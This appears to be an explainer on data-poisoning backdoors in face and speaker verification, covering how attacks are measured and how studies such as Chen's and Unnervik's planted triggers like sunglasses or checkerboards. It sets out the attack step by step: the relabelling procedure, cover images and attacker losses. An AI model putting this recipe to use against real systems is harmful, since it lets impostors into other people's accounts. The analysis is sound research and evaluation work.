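# Data poisoning attacks on biometric verification and how attack success is measured

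## What is a biometric verification system, and how can training data corrupt it?

A biometric verification system automatically checks whether a person is who they claim to be. It compares a fresh sample of their face, voice or other physical or behavioural trait with a reference stored earlier for the claimed identity. This one-to-one comparison differs from identification, which is a one-to-many search of a whole gallery for a face that comes without a claimed name. People use verification to unlock phones, approve payments and pass through border gates.

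Current biometric verification systems use a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled samples to tell people apart. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of that collection. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a particular feature appears in the input. A backdoored system still verifies everyone else correctly but accepts a chosen impostor as a chosen enrolled person when, for example, the impostor wears a certain pair of glasses. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) date the first demonstrations on neural networks to 2017. Researchers have since adapted the attacks to faces and voices, and their papers report how often the attacks succeed, though they do not all measure success in the same way.

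### From enrolment to decision

Suppose a bank customer, Ana, enrols her face. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a survey with experiments on complete face recognition systems, describes the usual steps. A camera takes a picture. One neural network, the detector, finds the face and marks landmarks on it. The system crops the face and uses the landmarks to align it to a standard position. Another network, the spoof detector, classifies the image as showing either a live person or only a printed photo or a screen. If the face passes, the feature extractor turns it into an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers in the paper's set-up. The system stores that list as Ana's template.

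Even simple steps affect accuracy. Aligning faces after detection raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an embedding network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025).

Later somebody opens the bank's app and claims to be Ana. The new picture, called the probe, goes through the same steps and comes out as a second embedding. What remains is to decide whether two lists of numbers are close enough. A common measure is cosine similarity:

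cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists drawn as arrows in space. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point the same way. Some papers instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so small values mean a close match.

In a toy example, the system represents each face with three numbers. Ana's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and her probe on a later day is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Ben, who claims to be Ana, produces the probe (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.48 to her template. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts Ana and rejects Ben.

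### Where to set the threshold

Real scores are messier. Two pictures of one person differ in light, pose and age, and some strangers look alike, so the scores of genuine and impostor comparisons overlap. Say a tester makes ten comparisons of people with themselves and gets the similarities 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.42. Ten comparisons between different people give 0.58, 0.49, 0.44, 0.37, 0.31, 0.26, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02. The errors then depend on where the tester puts the threshold:

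| Threshold | False match rate (FMR): different people, wrongly accepted | False non-match rate (FNMR): same person, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 60% |

A higher threshold can only lower the FMR and raise the FNMR. At a threshold of 0.50, both rates are 10%, and this shared value is the equal error rate (EER). Plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds gives the detection error trade-off curve. A better system has a curve closer to the corner where both errors are zero. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-1, includes the curve among its reporting methods, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting*.

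The EER is useful for ranking systems because it is a single number and doesn't require choosing a threshold. It describes a system in use poorly, because an operator who cares about security will set the threshold well above the point where the two error rates are equal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has changed how it uses the EER in its rules for logging in to government services. The 2016 draft specified an EER of 1 in 1,000 or better, alongside an FMR of 1 in 1,000, as Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines* reported. The accuracy requirement in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) no longer mentions the EER. Systems must instead have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, at one fixed threshold, and an FNMR under 5% is recommended.

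Good face algorithms easily meet that standard. NIST also runs a continuing test of one-to-one face algorithms, with more than 350 entries and a default FMR of one in a million. At that setting, even the algorithm ranked 112th in one category had an FNMR of 0.0108, so it rejected about one genuine user in ninety, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Establishing rates this low takes many comparisons. To be 95% confident that the FMR is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent impostor comparisons with no false matches. The ten comparisons in the toy example are too few to rule out even an FMR of 25%.

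All these figures concern what the standards call zero-effort impostors, people who present their own face while claiming to be someone else. NIST warns that the FMR "does not account for active impersonation attacks", which is one reason it allows biometrics only with a physical authenticator, something the user has. An operator can therefore infer very little from a low FMR about how well the system resists an attacker who has prepared.

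### Why the people in the test are strangers to the network

The developer trains the feature extractor once, mostly on people with no connection to the bank, and the bank does not retrain it when a customer joins. The network therefore has to produce useful embeddings for faces that were not in its training data, which is called the open-set setting. A closed-set classifier instead has a fixed list of, say, 1,000 identities, returns a probability for each, and picks the most probable. It needs no template or threshold, but it cannot correctly identify anyone outside the list.

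Much of the literature on backdoors in face recognition is about classifiers rather than verification systems. Both Le Roux and colleagues and Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, criticize this focus. Attacking a classifier is comparatively simple because the target is one of a fixed list of names, and the poisoned samples teach the network to answer with that name. A verification network has no such list at test time, so the attacker has to move an embedding close enough to a stored template to pass the threshold. That template may belong to someone whose face was never in the training data. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes the same complication for voices. An attack that works on a classifier may well carry over to verification, but this has to be demonstrated.

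### Poisoned samples, labels and triggers

Training an open-set network still uses identity labels. They determine which samples the training procedure pulls together in the embedding space and which it pushes apart. The procedure adjusts the network to reduce the total error over all samples. It cannot distinguish an attacker's samples from the rest, so those samples also affect what the network learns.

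In poison-label poisoning, which Guo and colleagues call a corrupted-label attack, the attacker changes the labels too. A typical poisoned sample is a picture of the impostor with the trigger added, labeled with the target's name. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct. The attacker might add the trigger only to pictures of the target, so that the network learns to treat the trigger as one of the target's features. This is harder to spot because a reviewer who compares names with faces will find no mismatch. It also tends to need more poisoned samples, according to NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning.

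Researchers usually measure the amount of poisoning by the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by the total number of samples. This rate can be misleading when an attack concentrates on one person. If an attacker adds 50 pictures to a collection of 100,000, the poisoning rate is only about 0.05%. But if all 50 are labeled with the name of one target who has only 50 genuine pictures in the collection, half of the pictures under that name come from the attacker. Guo and colleagues define a separate measure for this share, the class poisoning ratio.

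For images, one formula describes most triggers:

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

- x is the original picture, a grid of pixel values.
- p is the trigger pattern, on a grid of the same size.
- m is the mask, which gives for each pixel a number from 0 to 1: how much of the trigger shows there.
- x' is the poisoned picture.

If m is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, the trigger looks like an opaque sticker on an otherwise unchanged face. If m is 0.1 everywhere, the trigger faintly covers the whole picture. For example, a pixel of brightness 200 under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. An attacker can also photograph people wearing the trigger instead of editing it into images. NIST's report cites work by Wenger and colleagues that used sunglasses and earrings this way.

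Unnervik and colleagues illustrate the effect with pictures of two actors, Rowan Atkinson and Bruce Lee. The network computes the distance between two pictures, and a distance of 0.25 or less counts as a match. Two pictures of Atkinson are 0.12 apart, while a picture of Lee is 1.32 from Atkinson's and is clearly rejected. When a checkerboard pattern is added to Lee's picture, the backdoored network places it 0.19 from Atkinson's, so the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. The patterned picture is also 0.87 from Lee's ordinary picture, so the two no longer match.

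Without the trigger, the network behaves almost normally, which keeps the buyer from rejecting it. In Unnervik and colleagues' experiments with FaceNet, accuracy on clean pictures was about 84% with a backdoor and about 86% without one. An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to detect the backdoor. Ten thousand people make about 50 million pairs, and a backdoor for one impostor and one target affects only one of them, and only while the impostor shows the trigger, so the measured false match rate (FMR) hardly changes.

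### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example and a spoof

Eyeglasses also appear in an older kind of attack that uses adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to fool a network nobody has tampered with. Sharif and colleagues, whose work NIST describes, printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made a face recognition system take the wearer for someone else. The pattern had to be exact because it exploited weaknesses the network already had. An attacker who plants a backdoor can instead choose ordinary glasses from a shop, but they work only on the network with the poisoned training.

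A spoof, or presentation attack, is a fake sample of the target, such as a printed photo, a replayed video, or a mask. The feature extractor is correct to match a photo of Ana to Ana's template, because the photo does show Ana. The error is accepting a photo in place of a person, which the spoof detector is meant to prevent. NIST's login rules require one for face recognition.

Running the same trial on an unpoisoned network separates the cases quite well. The spoof still works if it gets past the spoof detector, and the adversarial example often still works. The backdoor should stop working, so if the impostor is still accepted, the poisoning was not the cause. These attacks can also be combined. The spoof detector is itself a trained network, and *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) presents a way to poison its training data so that it misses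 particular spoofs. Other attacks target the stored template and don't alter any network in the system.

### Who is in a position to poison

Few organisations build a face recognition system entirely by themselves. They may buy or download the pictures, rent the computers or hire a contractor for the training, and many start from a pretrained network that someone else has put online. Unnervik and colleagues count each of these as an opportunity for attack, along with a malicious employee joining the team that collects the data or trains the network. A backdoor in a downloaded network can survive even if the organisation fine-tunes the network on its own clean data.

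These people have different amounts of control over training. A dataset supplier controls the pictures and perhaps the labels. If the buyer does the labelling, the supplier can use only clean-label poisoning. *From Detection to Correction*, a 2025 defence paper, assumes much the same limits for an intruder, who can write to a biometric system's training data but must keep the labels correct, and who uses triggers such as cosmetic changes to the face. A training contractor or the publisher of a pretrained network can do all of that and also change the training procedure. Such an attacker might add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to directly reward the network for placing trigger-bearing faces next to other people's. An insider may belong to either group, depending on the job.

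Guo and colleagues call the two situations partial and full control, and which one a paper assumes matters when comparing its success rate with another's. Full control is the stronger assumption. Until recently, the only all-to-one backdoor for the modern type of face feature extractor required it. Le Roux and colleagues then got the same kind of attack to work with poisoned data alone, so possible attackers now include people who supply only some of the network's training images, as well as those who train it. They call the data-only attacker "black-box", but NIST's report uses that term for an attacker who knows little about the network and can only query it. Because the term has both meanings, what the attacker controls is a better guide than the label.

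In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data, and someone must later show the trigger to the system. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. To trigger a backdoor in a face system, a person can stand in front of the camera, or a doctored image can be fed into the system, bypassing the camera. A person at the camera faces the same limits on repeated attempts as anyone else. NIST's login rules allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has a qualifying spoof detector, before the system must impose delays.

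### Three kinds of impersonation

Backdoors for verification systems come in three forms, which differ in who gets in and as whom:

| Form | Who gets in | As whom | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One chosen impostor, with the trigger | One chosen target | The target enrols normally |
| All-to-one | Anyone with the trigger | One identity, often an accomplice | The accomplice enrols with the same trigger |
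| Universal impersonation (master key, master face) | One attacker | Any enrolled person | Everyone enrols normally |

In a closed-set classifier, an all-to-one backdoor makes the network output one fixed name whenever it sees the trigger. An open-set network doesn't output names, so the poisoned training instead teaches it to map all faces with the trigger to a reserved region of the embedding space. Any two people wearing the trigger therefore match each other. The attack needs an accomplice because someone must already have a template in that region. Once an insider has enrolled wearing the trigger, anyone else wearing it can enter under the insider's name.

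That is a security failure, for example where one employee's pass would open a building to a whole group, but it doesn't harm customers who enrolled honestly. The one-to-one form does harm them. Universal impersonation would put every account at risk without any accomplice, which makes it the most alarming of the three forms and the most difficult to build. A success rate for one form gives little information about the others.

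### Cases outside research

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of anyone using a poisoned biometric model outside research. Criminals do attack face verification, but in the following cases they used simpler methods that did not involve training data. NIST recounts that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get the same service to accept fake driver's licences, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

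Real poisoning attacks have occurred outside biometrics. NIST's examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from data the public sent them, so the attackers didn't need access to the training pipeline. Attackers don't have this easy route into a face network that its developer trains once and then releases.

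*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), published in December, opens with the finding that 250 tampered documents are enough to give a language model a backdoor. The recent example closest to a biometric attack is a research demonstration that Zorz (2026) reported in October in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*. In it, a backdoored speech model alters its transcript when it hears one particular voice, and the altered transcript can then cause AI agents to move money. The voice triggers the backdoor, but the model does not verify anyone's identity.

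It is debatable how reassuring the lack of cases is. Unnervik and colleagues think detection methods are too immature to establish whether real-world attacks have happened, and that one can only speculate about them. A successful backdoor would also be hard to notice from the outside, because the system would log the impostor's visit as an ordinary match.

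## How can poisoned data make one chosen person match another?

All known cases of these backdoors come from research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, were among the first to build one. They trained a face classifier that identified almost anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a person they had chosen. Later work narrowed the attack to one impostor and one target, which proved much harder.

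### An accessory as the key

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, to name the person in each frame. Their attacker knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data and can only add a few pictures. To make these pictures, the researchers digitally added a pair of purple sunglasses to faces of random people and labelled every picture with the target's name.

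With 57 poisoned pictures in its training data, the classifier named the target for more than 90% of the faces wearing the sunglasses, counting only answers with a probability above 0.85. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network. The attack never worked when the researchers tried other glasses as a "wrong key".

Fifty-seven poisoned pictures make up about 0.01% of the whole collection. But the average person in it has about 470 pictures, so about one in nine pictures labeled with a typical target's name would be poisoned. DeepID's training drew 90 pictures of each person per pass through the data, so each pass would have included about ten poisoned pictures under the target's name.

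This is an all-to-one attack, since the glasses work for whoever puts them on. The same paper has another attack that comes closer to one-to-one, in which the key is a single photograph of one man. The researchers made five copies of it, changed each pixel at random by at most 5 brightness levels out of 255, and labelled the copies as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong name for the photograph and for 20 new noisy copies of it. That is a success rate of 100% from five poisoned samples, but every test picture was a near-duplicate of a training picture. The result shows that a network can memorise a photograph under the wrong name. It doesn't show that the man in the photograph could pass as the target in front of a camera on another day, which a one-to-one attack requires.

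### The recipe for one impostor

Unnervik and colleagues built their backdoors on FaceNet and a public collection called CASIA-WebFace, which has nearly 500,000 pictures of more than 10,000 celebrities. The procedure is short:

1. Set aside 30% of each person's pictures for testing.
2. Pick an impostor and a target at random.
3. Copy the impostor's training pictures and put the trigger on every copy.
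4. Relabel the copies with the target's name.
5. Add them to the clean pictures, which still include the impostor's originals under his own name, and train the network.
6. Put the trigger on the impostor's test pictures and count how many the network assigns to the target.

Suppose the impostor and the target each have 50 pictures, which is about the average. Training then uses 35 of the impostor's pictures, plus 35 copies that have the trigger added and are labeled as the target. The target's label covers 70 pictures instead of 35. Unnervik and colleagues weighted each picture by 1/N, where N is the number of pictures under its label, so that the target's larger set would not count for more than anyone else's. The attack success rate (ASR) for this network would be measured on the impostor's other 15 pictures, so a single picture would change it by almost 7 percentage points.

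The relabelling works through the loss. Unnervik and colleagues trained with ArcFace, a common loss for face networks. During training, the network has an extra output layer that holds one vector for each person, the person's centre. For a picture with label y, the basic form of the loss is:

loss = −log( e^(s·cos(θ_y + δ)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + δ)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) )

- θ_j is the angle between the picture's embedding and the centre of person j.
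- δ is a fixed margin, which makes the task harder and forces each person's embeddings into a tighter cluster.
- s is a fixed scaling factor.

The loss gets smaller as the embedding turns towards the centre of the person on the label and away from the other centres. A poisoned copy is labelled as the target, so training moves the embedding of the impostor's face with the trigger towards the target's centre and away from the impostor's own. After training, the developer removes the layer with the centres and uses the embeddings directly.

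### Three demands that conflict

The finished network has to satisfy three demands at once:

- The impostor's face without the trigger must land near the impostor's centre.
- The target's face must land near the target's centre.
- The impostor's face with the trigger must land near the target's centre.

The first and the third are in tension, because the two pictures may be nearly identical. In the notation used earlier for triggers, x is the original picture, p the pattern and m the mask, and the difference between the two pictures is

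x' − x = m(p − x)

which is zero wherever the mask is zero. The distance the embedding has to travel, from one person's cluster to another's, is the same for any trigger. A smaller trigger has to produce that jump from a smaller change in the input. If it covers a twenty-fifth of the area at the same contrast, the length of x' − x is only a fifth as large, and the network has to respond five times as steeply.

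A face network normally learns to keep the embedding almost unchanged when a blemish or reflection appears on the cheek, because otherwise the system would keep rejecting genuine users. For the backdoor to work, the network must learn an exception, so that one pattern on one person's face changes the embedding a lot.

Chen and colleagues had already found that an attack's success depends on how much of the face the trigger changes, even though their attack could use anyone's face. In one variant, they made the glasses in the poisoned pictures nearly transparent so that a reviewer would overlook them, then used fully visible glasses in the test. With 57 poisoned pictures, the attack worked more than 90% of the time with large purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with large black-framed reading glasses, which cover much less around the eyes.

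A network that can't meet all three requirements may meet only two. Unnervik and colleagues saw networks that had high overall accuracy and a high ASR but no longer recognised the impostor or the target. This failure barely affects overall accuracy, because it involves only two people out of more than 10,000. They therefore measured each network's accuracy on all clean pictures, its ASR, its accuracy on the impostor's clean pictures, and its accuracy on the target's pictures.

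### The FaceNet results

They tried two triggers. The large one was a checkerboard patch over one cheek, and the small one was a white square around a single black pixel in the middle of the face. These are the averages over the networks they trained, with the standard deviation between networks after the ± sign:

| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean pictures | ASR | Accuracy on the impostor without trigger | Accuracy on the target |
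|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 84.39% ± 1.07 | 98.74% ± 4.50 | 92.51% ± 6.84 | 88.99% ± 4.79 |
| Small | 84.38% ± 2.21 | 39.35% ± 43.16 | 90.76% ± 9.02 | 83.46% ± 15.21 |

With either trigger, overall accuracy was about two points below that of an unpoisoned FaceNet. The attack success rate (ASR) was much higher with the large trigger, which nearly always worked.

With the small trigger, most of the networks must have had a backdoor that worked on either nearly all the impostor's pictures or hardly any. The ASR averaged 39.35%, with a standard deviation of 43 points across networks. If every network had an ASR near 39%, the standard deviation would be close to zero. The largest value possible with this average is about 49 points, which would occur if 39% of the networks had an ASR of 100% and the others had 0%. The measured value is not far below that maximum.

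So a result from a single small-trigger network is very weak evidence of how well the recipe works. Two research groups could follow the same recipe, train one network each, and correctly measure success rates of 95% and 2%. The first would report a strong attack, and the second would conclude that it fails. Researchers can only find out how often the recipe works by repeating the training with different pairs of people.

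The spread matters more to an attacker who only supplies data than to a contractor who trains the network. The data supplier gets one attempt, because someone else trains the network and may do so only once. The contractor can train several networks, test each of them and deliver one whose backdoor works, so an unreliable method mainly adds computing time.

Unnervik and colleagues' procedure resembles the contractor's. To get enough working small-trigger backdoors, they ran more experiments and extended training from the usual 100 passes through the data to as many as 500. They then kept only the networks that scored at least 80% on all four measures, which left 23 with the large trigger and 6 with the small one. Their proposed defence, which compares the embeddings of two networks, was for use against these networks. An attacker who supplies only pictures can't extend the training or discard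 failed networks, so the results are better evidence about contractors and publishers of pretrained networks than about data suppliers.

### Does the trigger work for other people too?

A one-to-one backdoor should let only the impostor match the target. The poisoning method doesn't guarantee this, because the network may learn a simpler rule than the attacker intended, namely that anyone who shows the pattern is the target. Both rules give the same result on the poisoned pictures.

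A backdoor trained on one class can also affect others, as an experiment on traffic signs shows. *Demon in the Variant* added a box-shaped trigger to 200 training pictures of one kind of sign and relabelled them as another kind. The trained model classified 99.6% of triggered test pictures of the first kind as the second. It did the same with 54.6% of triggered pictures across all 43 kinds, although no other kind had appeared with the trigger in training.

 

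*Demon in the Variant* (2019) largely restricts the backdoor to one chosen class by adding cover images, which are pictures of other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. They teach the network not to respond to the trigger alone. When poisoned pictures made up 2% of the training set and cover images 0.1%, the backdoor worked on 97.0% of triggered pictures of the chosen class and 12.1% of triggered pictures of other classes. Raising the share of cover images to 1% reduced the rate for other classes to 4.7%. Without cover images, similar amounts of poison affected around 60% of all triggered pictures.

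The same approach works on a small face classifier. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) used pictures of 60 public figures, with sunglasses as the trigger. Each of the 50 poisoned pictures showed the target at full size, so its label looked correct to a reviewer, but showed the impostor in sunglasses once the training software shrank it to the network's input size. With ten cover images of other people in sunglasses, the attack succeeded for 97.2% of the impostor's triggered pictures and 1.7% of other people's. Using 50 cover images lowered the rate for other people to 0.6% but also lowered the impostor's to 75.8%, so an attacker has to trade some reliability for exclusivity.

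Unnervik and colleagues' poisoning method uses no cover images, and none of their four measures includes other people wearing the trigger. Some of the networks they count as one-to-one may therefore also match other people to the target when they have a checkerboard on the cheek. A tester could check this by putting the trigger on other people's test pictures and counting how many the network assigns to the target.

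### Some people are easier to impersonate

The pairs in the paper were random. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024), a doctoral thesis, examines whether the choice of people matters. Unnervik selected 16 celebrities from CASIA-WebFace, two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups. He assigned the groups by eye because the collection has no ethnicity labels. He then trained one FaceNet for every ordered pair (16 × 15 = 240 networks), with the checkerboard as the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the network reached 80% on all four measures.

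Adding up his results by person gives 94 successes, or 39%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which used the same network, picture collection and checkerboard position, and whose large-trigger averages were so high that most networks must have passed. The choice of people may explain part of the gap, since the thesis used the same 16 throughout. In any case, 98.74% looks more like what the attack achieves under good conditions than what an attacker with a particular target should expect.

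Attack success varied widely with the person being impersonated. Brandy Norwood, Regina King and Tia Carrere were each successfully impersonated in 11 of 15 attempts, while Jonathan Tucker and Preity Zinta never were. Success varied less with the impostor, from 1 in 15 attempts for Tucker to 9 in 15 for Anil Kapoor and Joan Chen. People who often succeeded as impostors were not always easy to impersonate. James Taylor, for example, succeeded 7 times as an impostor but was impersonated only once.

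With only fifteen attempts per target, even a target with no successes could have a true success rate of up to about 18%, if the attempts were independent. That is still far below 11 in 15, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the extremes. The evidence for individual pairs is much weaker because Unnervik trained only one network for each, and a pair that failed might well succeed on a second run.

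He also grouped the results by gender and ethnicity. Attacks on women succeeded more often than attacks on men (49.2% against 29.2%). Black celebrities were the easiest group to impersonate, at 61.7%, and when the impostor was also Black, 11 of 12 attacks succeeded. But each ethnic group had only four people, and the four Black celebrities had 492, 311, 171 and 134 pictures, compared with an average of about 50 per person in the collection. Their higher rate could therefore reflect ethnicity, the number of pictures, or both.

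The number of pictures does seem to matter. Success peaked at around 100 pictures per person, for both impostors and targets, and fell with more or fewer. With few pictures, the network has too little to learn the person from. Unnervik finds the decline above 100 harder to explain. He suspects that it comes from pairing someone who has many pictures with someone who has few, which would also explain the success within the Black group, where everyone had many. But 492 pictures against 134 is still an uneven pairing. Trimming everyone to 100 pictures and repeating the attacks would test his explanation directly.

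Chen and colleagues had seen similar differences in a small test with real glasses. Five friends put them on and posed at five angles. For each friend, the researchers trained a model on photographs of the other four, plus digitally edited pictures, and tested it on photographs of the friend left out. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned pictures, all the photographs of two friends passed as the target, but some photographs of the other three still failed with 200 poisoned pictures.

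The thesis compares triggers as well, in a smaller experiment with 20 networks:

| Trigger | Size | Successful networks |
|---|---|---|
| Flower tattoo | Medium | 7 of 7 |
| Checkerboard | Medium | 3 of 5 |
| White square | Small | 1 of 5 |
| Eyebrow | Small | 0 of 3 |

Size clearly matters here. If it made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 of 12 against 1 of 8 would occur about 3 times in 1,000. Unnervik also suggests that the flower beats the checkerboard because its organic shapes resemble features a face network already detects, while a checkerboard needs its own detectors. That is plausible, but there are too few results to support it. If the two triggers were equally good, both failures would fall on the checkerboard about 15% of the time.

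### Classified as the target, but not always matched

All the success rates so far come from classification. In step 6 of the recipe, the attack succeeds if the network scores the target highest among the people in its training data. A top score does not guarantee a match with the target's stored template.

Suppose the impostor's face with the trigger has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the target's centre, 0.40 to the impostor's own and less to everyone else's. The classifier labels the face as the target's, and the trial counts as a success. But if the similarity to the target's stored template is also about 0.45 and the threshold is 0.7, the verification system rejects the impostor.

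In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that worked for identification would not have carried over to verification. Besides DeepID, they attacked VGG-Face, a 38-layer network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on clean pictures. They trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data. With 230 poisoned pictures, the purple sunglasses reached an ASR of 93.13%. But a verification system would discard the last layer, which turns features into names, and use the embeddings from the 37 clean layers, which would contain no backdoor.

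Unnervik and colleagues trained the embeddings themselves on the poisoned data, so their backdoors are not confined to a layer that the developer removes. But a good classification score did not always mean a good backdoor. They mapped the embeddings of two small-trigger networks in two dimensions. In one, the impostor's pictures with the trigger moved closer to the target's, as intended, though the impostor's ordinary pictures also shifted somewhat. In the other, the pictures with the trigger ended up farther from the target's, and the target's own pictures did not form a cluster, even though the network had met the requirement of at least 80% on every measure. Distances on such maps are only approximate, as Unnervik notes in the thesis, so they can't replace a count of how many impostor pictures pass a verification threshold.

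Such a count would also have to include people whose pictures were not in the training set. In the FaceNet experiments, the training set included pictures of both the impostor and the target, but it usually would not include a bank's customers.

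## Does the backdoor work on people who were not in the training data?

It can, but the evidence that poisoning the data is enough comes from all-to-one attacks, in which an accomplice enrols wearing the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues, who only poisoned data, got almost every pair of people outside the training data to match when both carried the trigger. A few months earlier, in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) reported that backdoors designed for classifiers perform poorly on new people, and proposed a training loss for attackers to use instead. The two groups trained very different networks and counted success differently, which explains at least part of the disagreement. Neither group tested a one-to-one attack in which both the impostor and the target were absent from the training data.

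### Why success on a classifier may not carry over

A classifier can identify a face as the target even when the face is too far from the target's template to pass verification. If a classifier for 100 people divides the embedding space about equally, it identifies about 1% of random faces as the target. A verification system with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 accepts only 0.01% of strangers as the target, so the region it accepts is about a hundred times smaller.

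The wearer's own features also counteract the trigger, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose the trigger pulls embeddings towards the target's centre, while each wearer's features pull at right angles to that centre and to everyone else's features. If θ is the angle between a wearer's embedding and the target's centre, the angle to the wearer's own centre is 90° − θ. The classifier therefore identifies the wearer as the target when θ is below 45°.

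At θ = 40°, the attack on the classifier succeeds, and the wearer's cosine similarity to the target's centre is cos 40° = 0.77. But a stored template comes from one picture and doesn't lie exactly at the centre. If the template's similarity to the centre is 0.85, the wearer's similarity to the template is about 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.65, and a system with a threshold of 0.7 rejects the wearer. The similarity between two different wearers is even lower, at cos² 40° = 0.59, because their embeddings share only the part that comes from the trigger.

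### Classifier backdoors on new faces

Voth and colleagues measured how large this problem is in practice on four face networks, FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace. MagFace's embeddings also encode picture quality, and QMagFace uses that quality when comparing faces. The triggers were a mask, a hat, a red square, and digital and physical sunglasses. They planted each backdoor in the conventional way, by training a classifier on 5 to 100 people, and then used the embeddings for verification on two public collections, LFW and WebFace.

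For each network, they fixed the FMR and measured the false non-match rate (FNMR), once for ordinary pictures and once for pictures with the trigger. In the second case, a non-match means that the attack failed. These are the results on LFW for ArcFace with the hat, after training on 100 people:

| FMR | Triggered faces that fail to match the target | Genuine comparisons that fail to match |
|---|---|---|
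| 1 in 10 | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0% | 19.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26.4% | 41.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.0% | 57.4% |

At the loosest threshold the backdoor looks perfect, but the system also lets in one in ten strangers who aren't wearing a hat. When the threshold is strict enough to let in only 1 in 10,000, as NIST's login rules require, about half of the attacks fail. The area under the curve (AUC) would not show this difference because it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered comparison scores higher than a random comparison between different people, and for this network it was 99.8%.

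The last column also matters because no bank would want a network that rejects more than half of its genuine customers, a point Voth and colleagues make about all their conventional backdoors. These rejections also affect how the attack figures should be read. At every threshold in the table, people wearing the hat match the target more often than genuine users match themselves. The network is so poor at telling strangers apart that only a very strict threshold keeps them out, and that threshold also rejects many attackers. A better network might have let more attackers through.

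ArcFace was the most favourable of the four networks for the attacker. With the same trigger, test collection and number of training people, the results at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 were:

| Network | Triggered faces that fail to match the target | Genuine comparisons that fail to match |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 26.4% | 41.0% |
| QMagFace | 60.7% | 63.3% |
| FaceNet | 71.6% | 44.6% |
| MagFace | 86.3% | 53.8% |

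The choice of trigger made a large difference for some networks. On WebFace, MagFace had an AUC between 85.2% and 97.5% with the hat as the trigger, depending on how many people it was trained on. With the red square, its AUC was between 47.8% and 56.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. ArcFace learned the red square, with an AUC of 99.8% after training on 100 people, but 34.8% of the attacks failed at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

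Training on more people improved ordinary recognition. ArcFace failed on 99.3% of genuine comparisons at the strictest threshold on LFW when trained on only 5 people, compared with 57.4% when trained on 100. The attack improved less steadily. Its failure rate with the hat fell from 93.2% with 5 people to 52.6% with 25, then fluctuated between 42.6% and 59.9%. Even 100 people is very few, since developers normally train face networks on thousands. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a backdoored classifier for a small group makes a bad verification system, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone poisons a full-size training collection.

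### Training the embeddings directly

Voth and colleagues' alternative is the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. Dane, one of the co-authors, had presented the idea in a bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). The loss has two parts:

loss = L_normal + L_trigger

The first part of the loss, L_normal, keeps the network behaving normally when there is no trigger, and the second, L_trigger, trains it to behave maliciously when there is one. A simple version could use an unpoisoned copy of the network as a reference. L_normal would grow as the network's embedding of an ordinary picture moved away from the copy's embedding of the same picture. L_trigger would grow with the distance between the embedding of a triggered face and that of the target.

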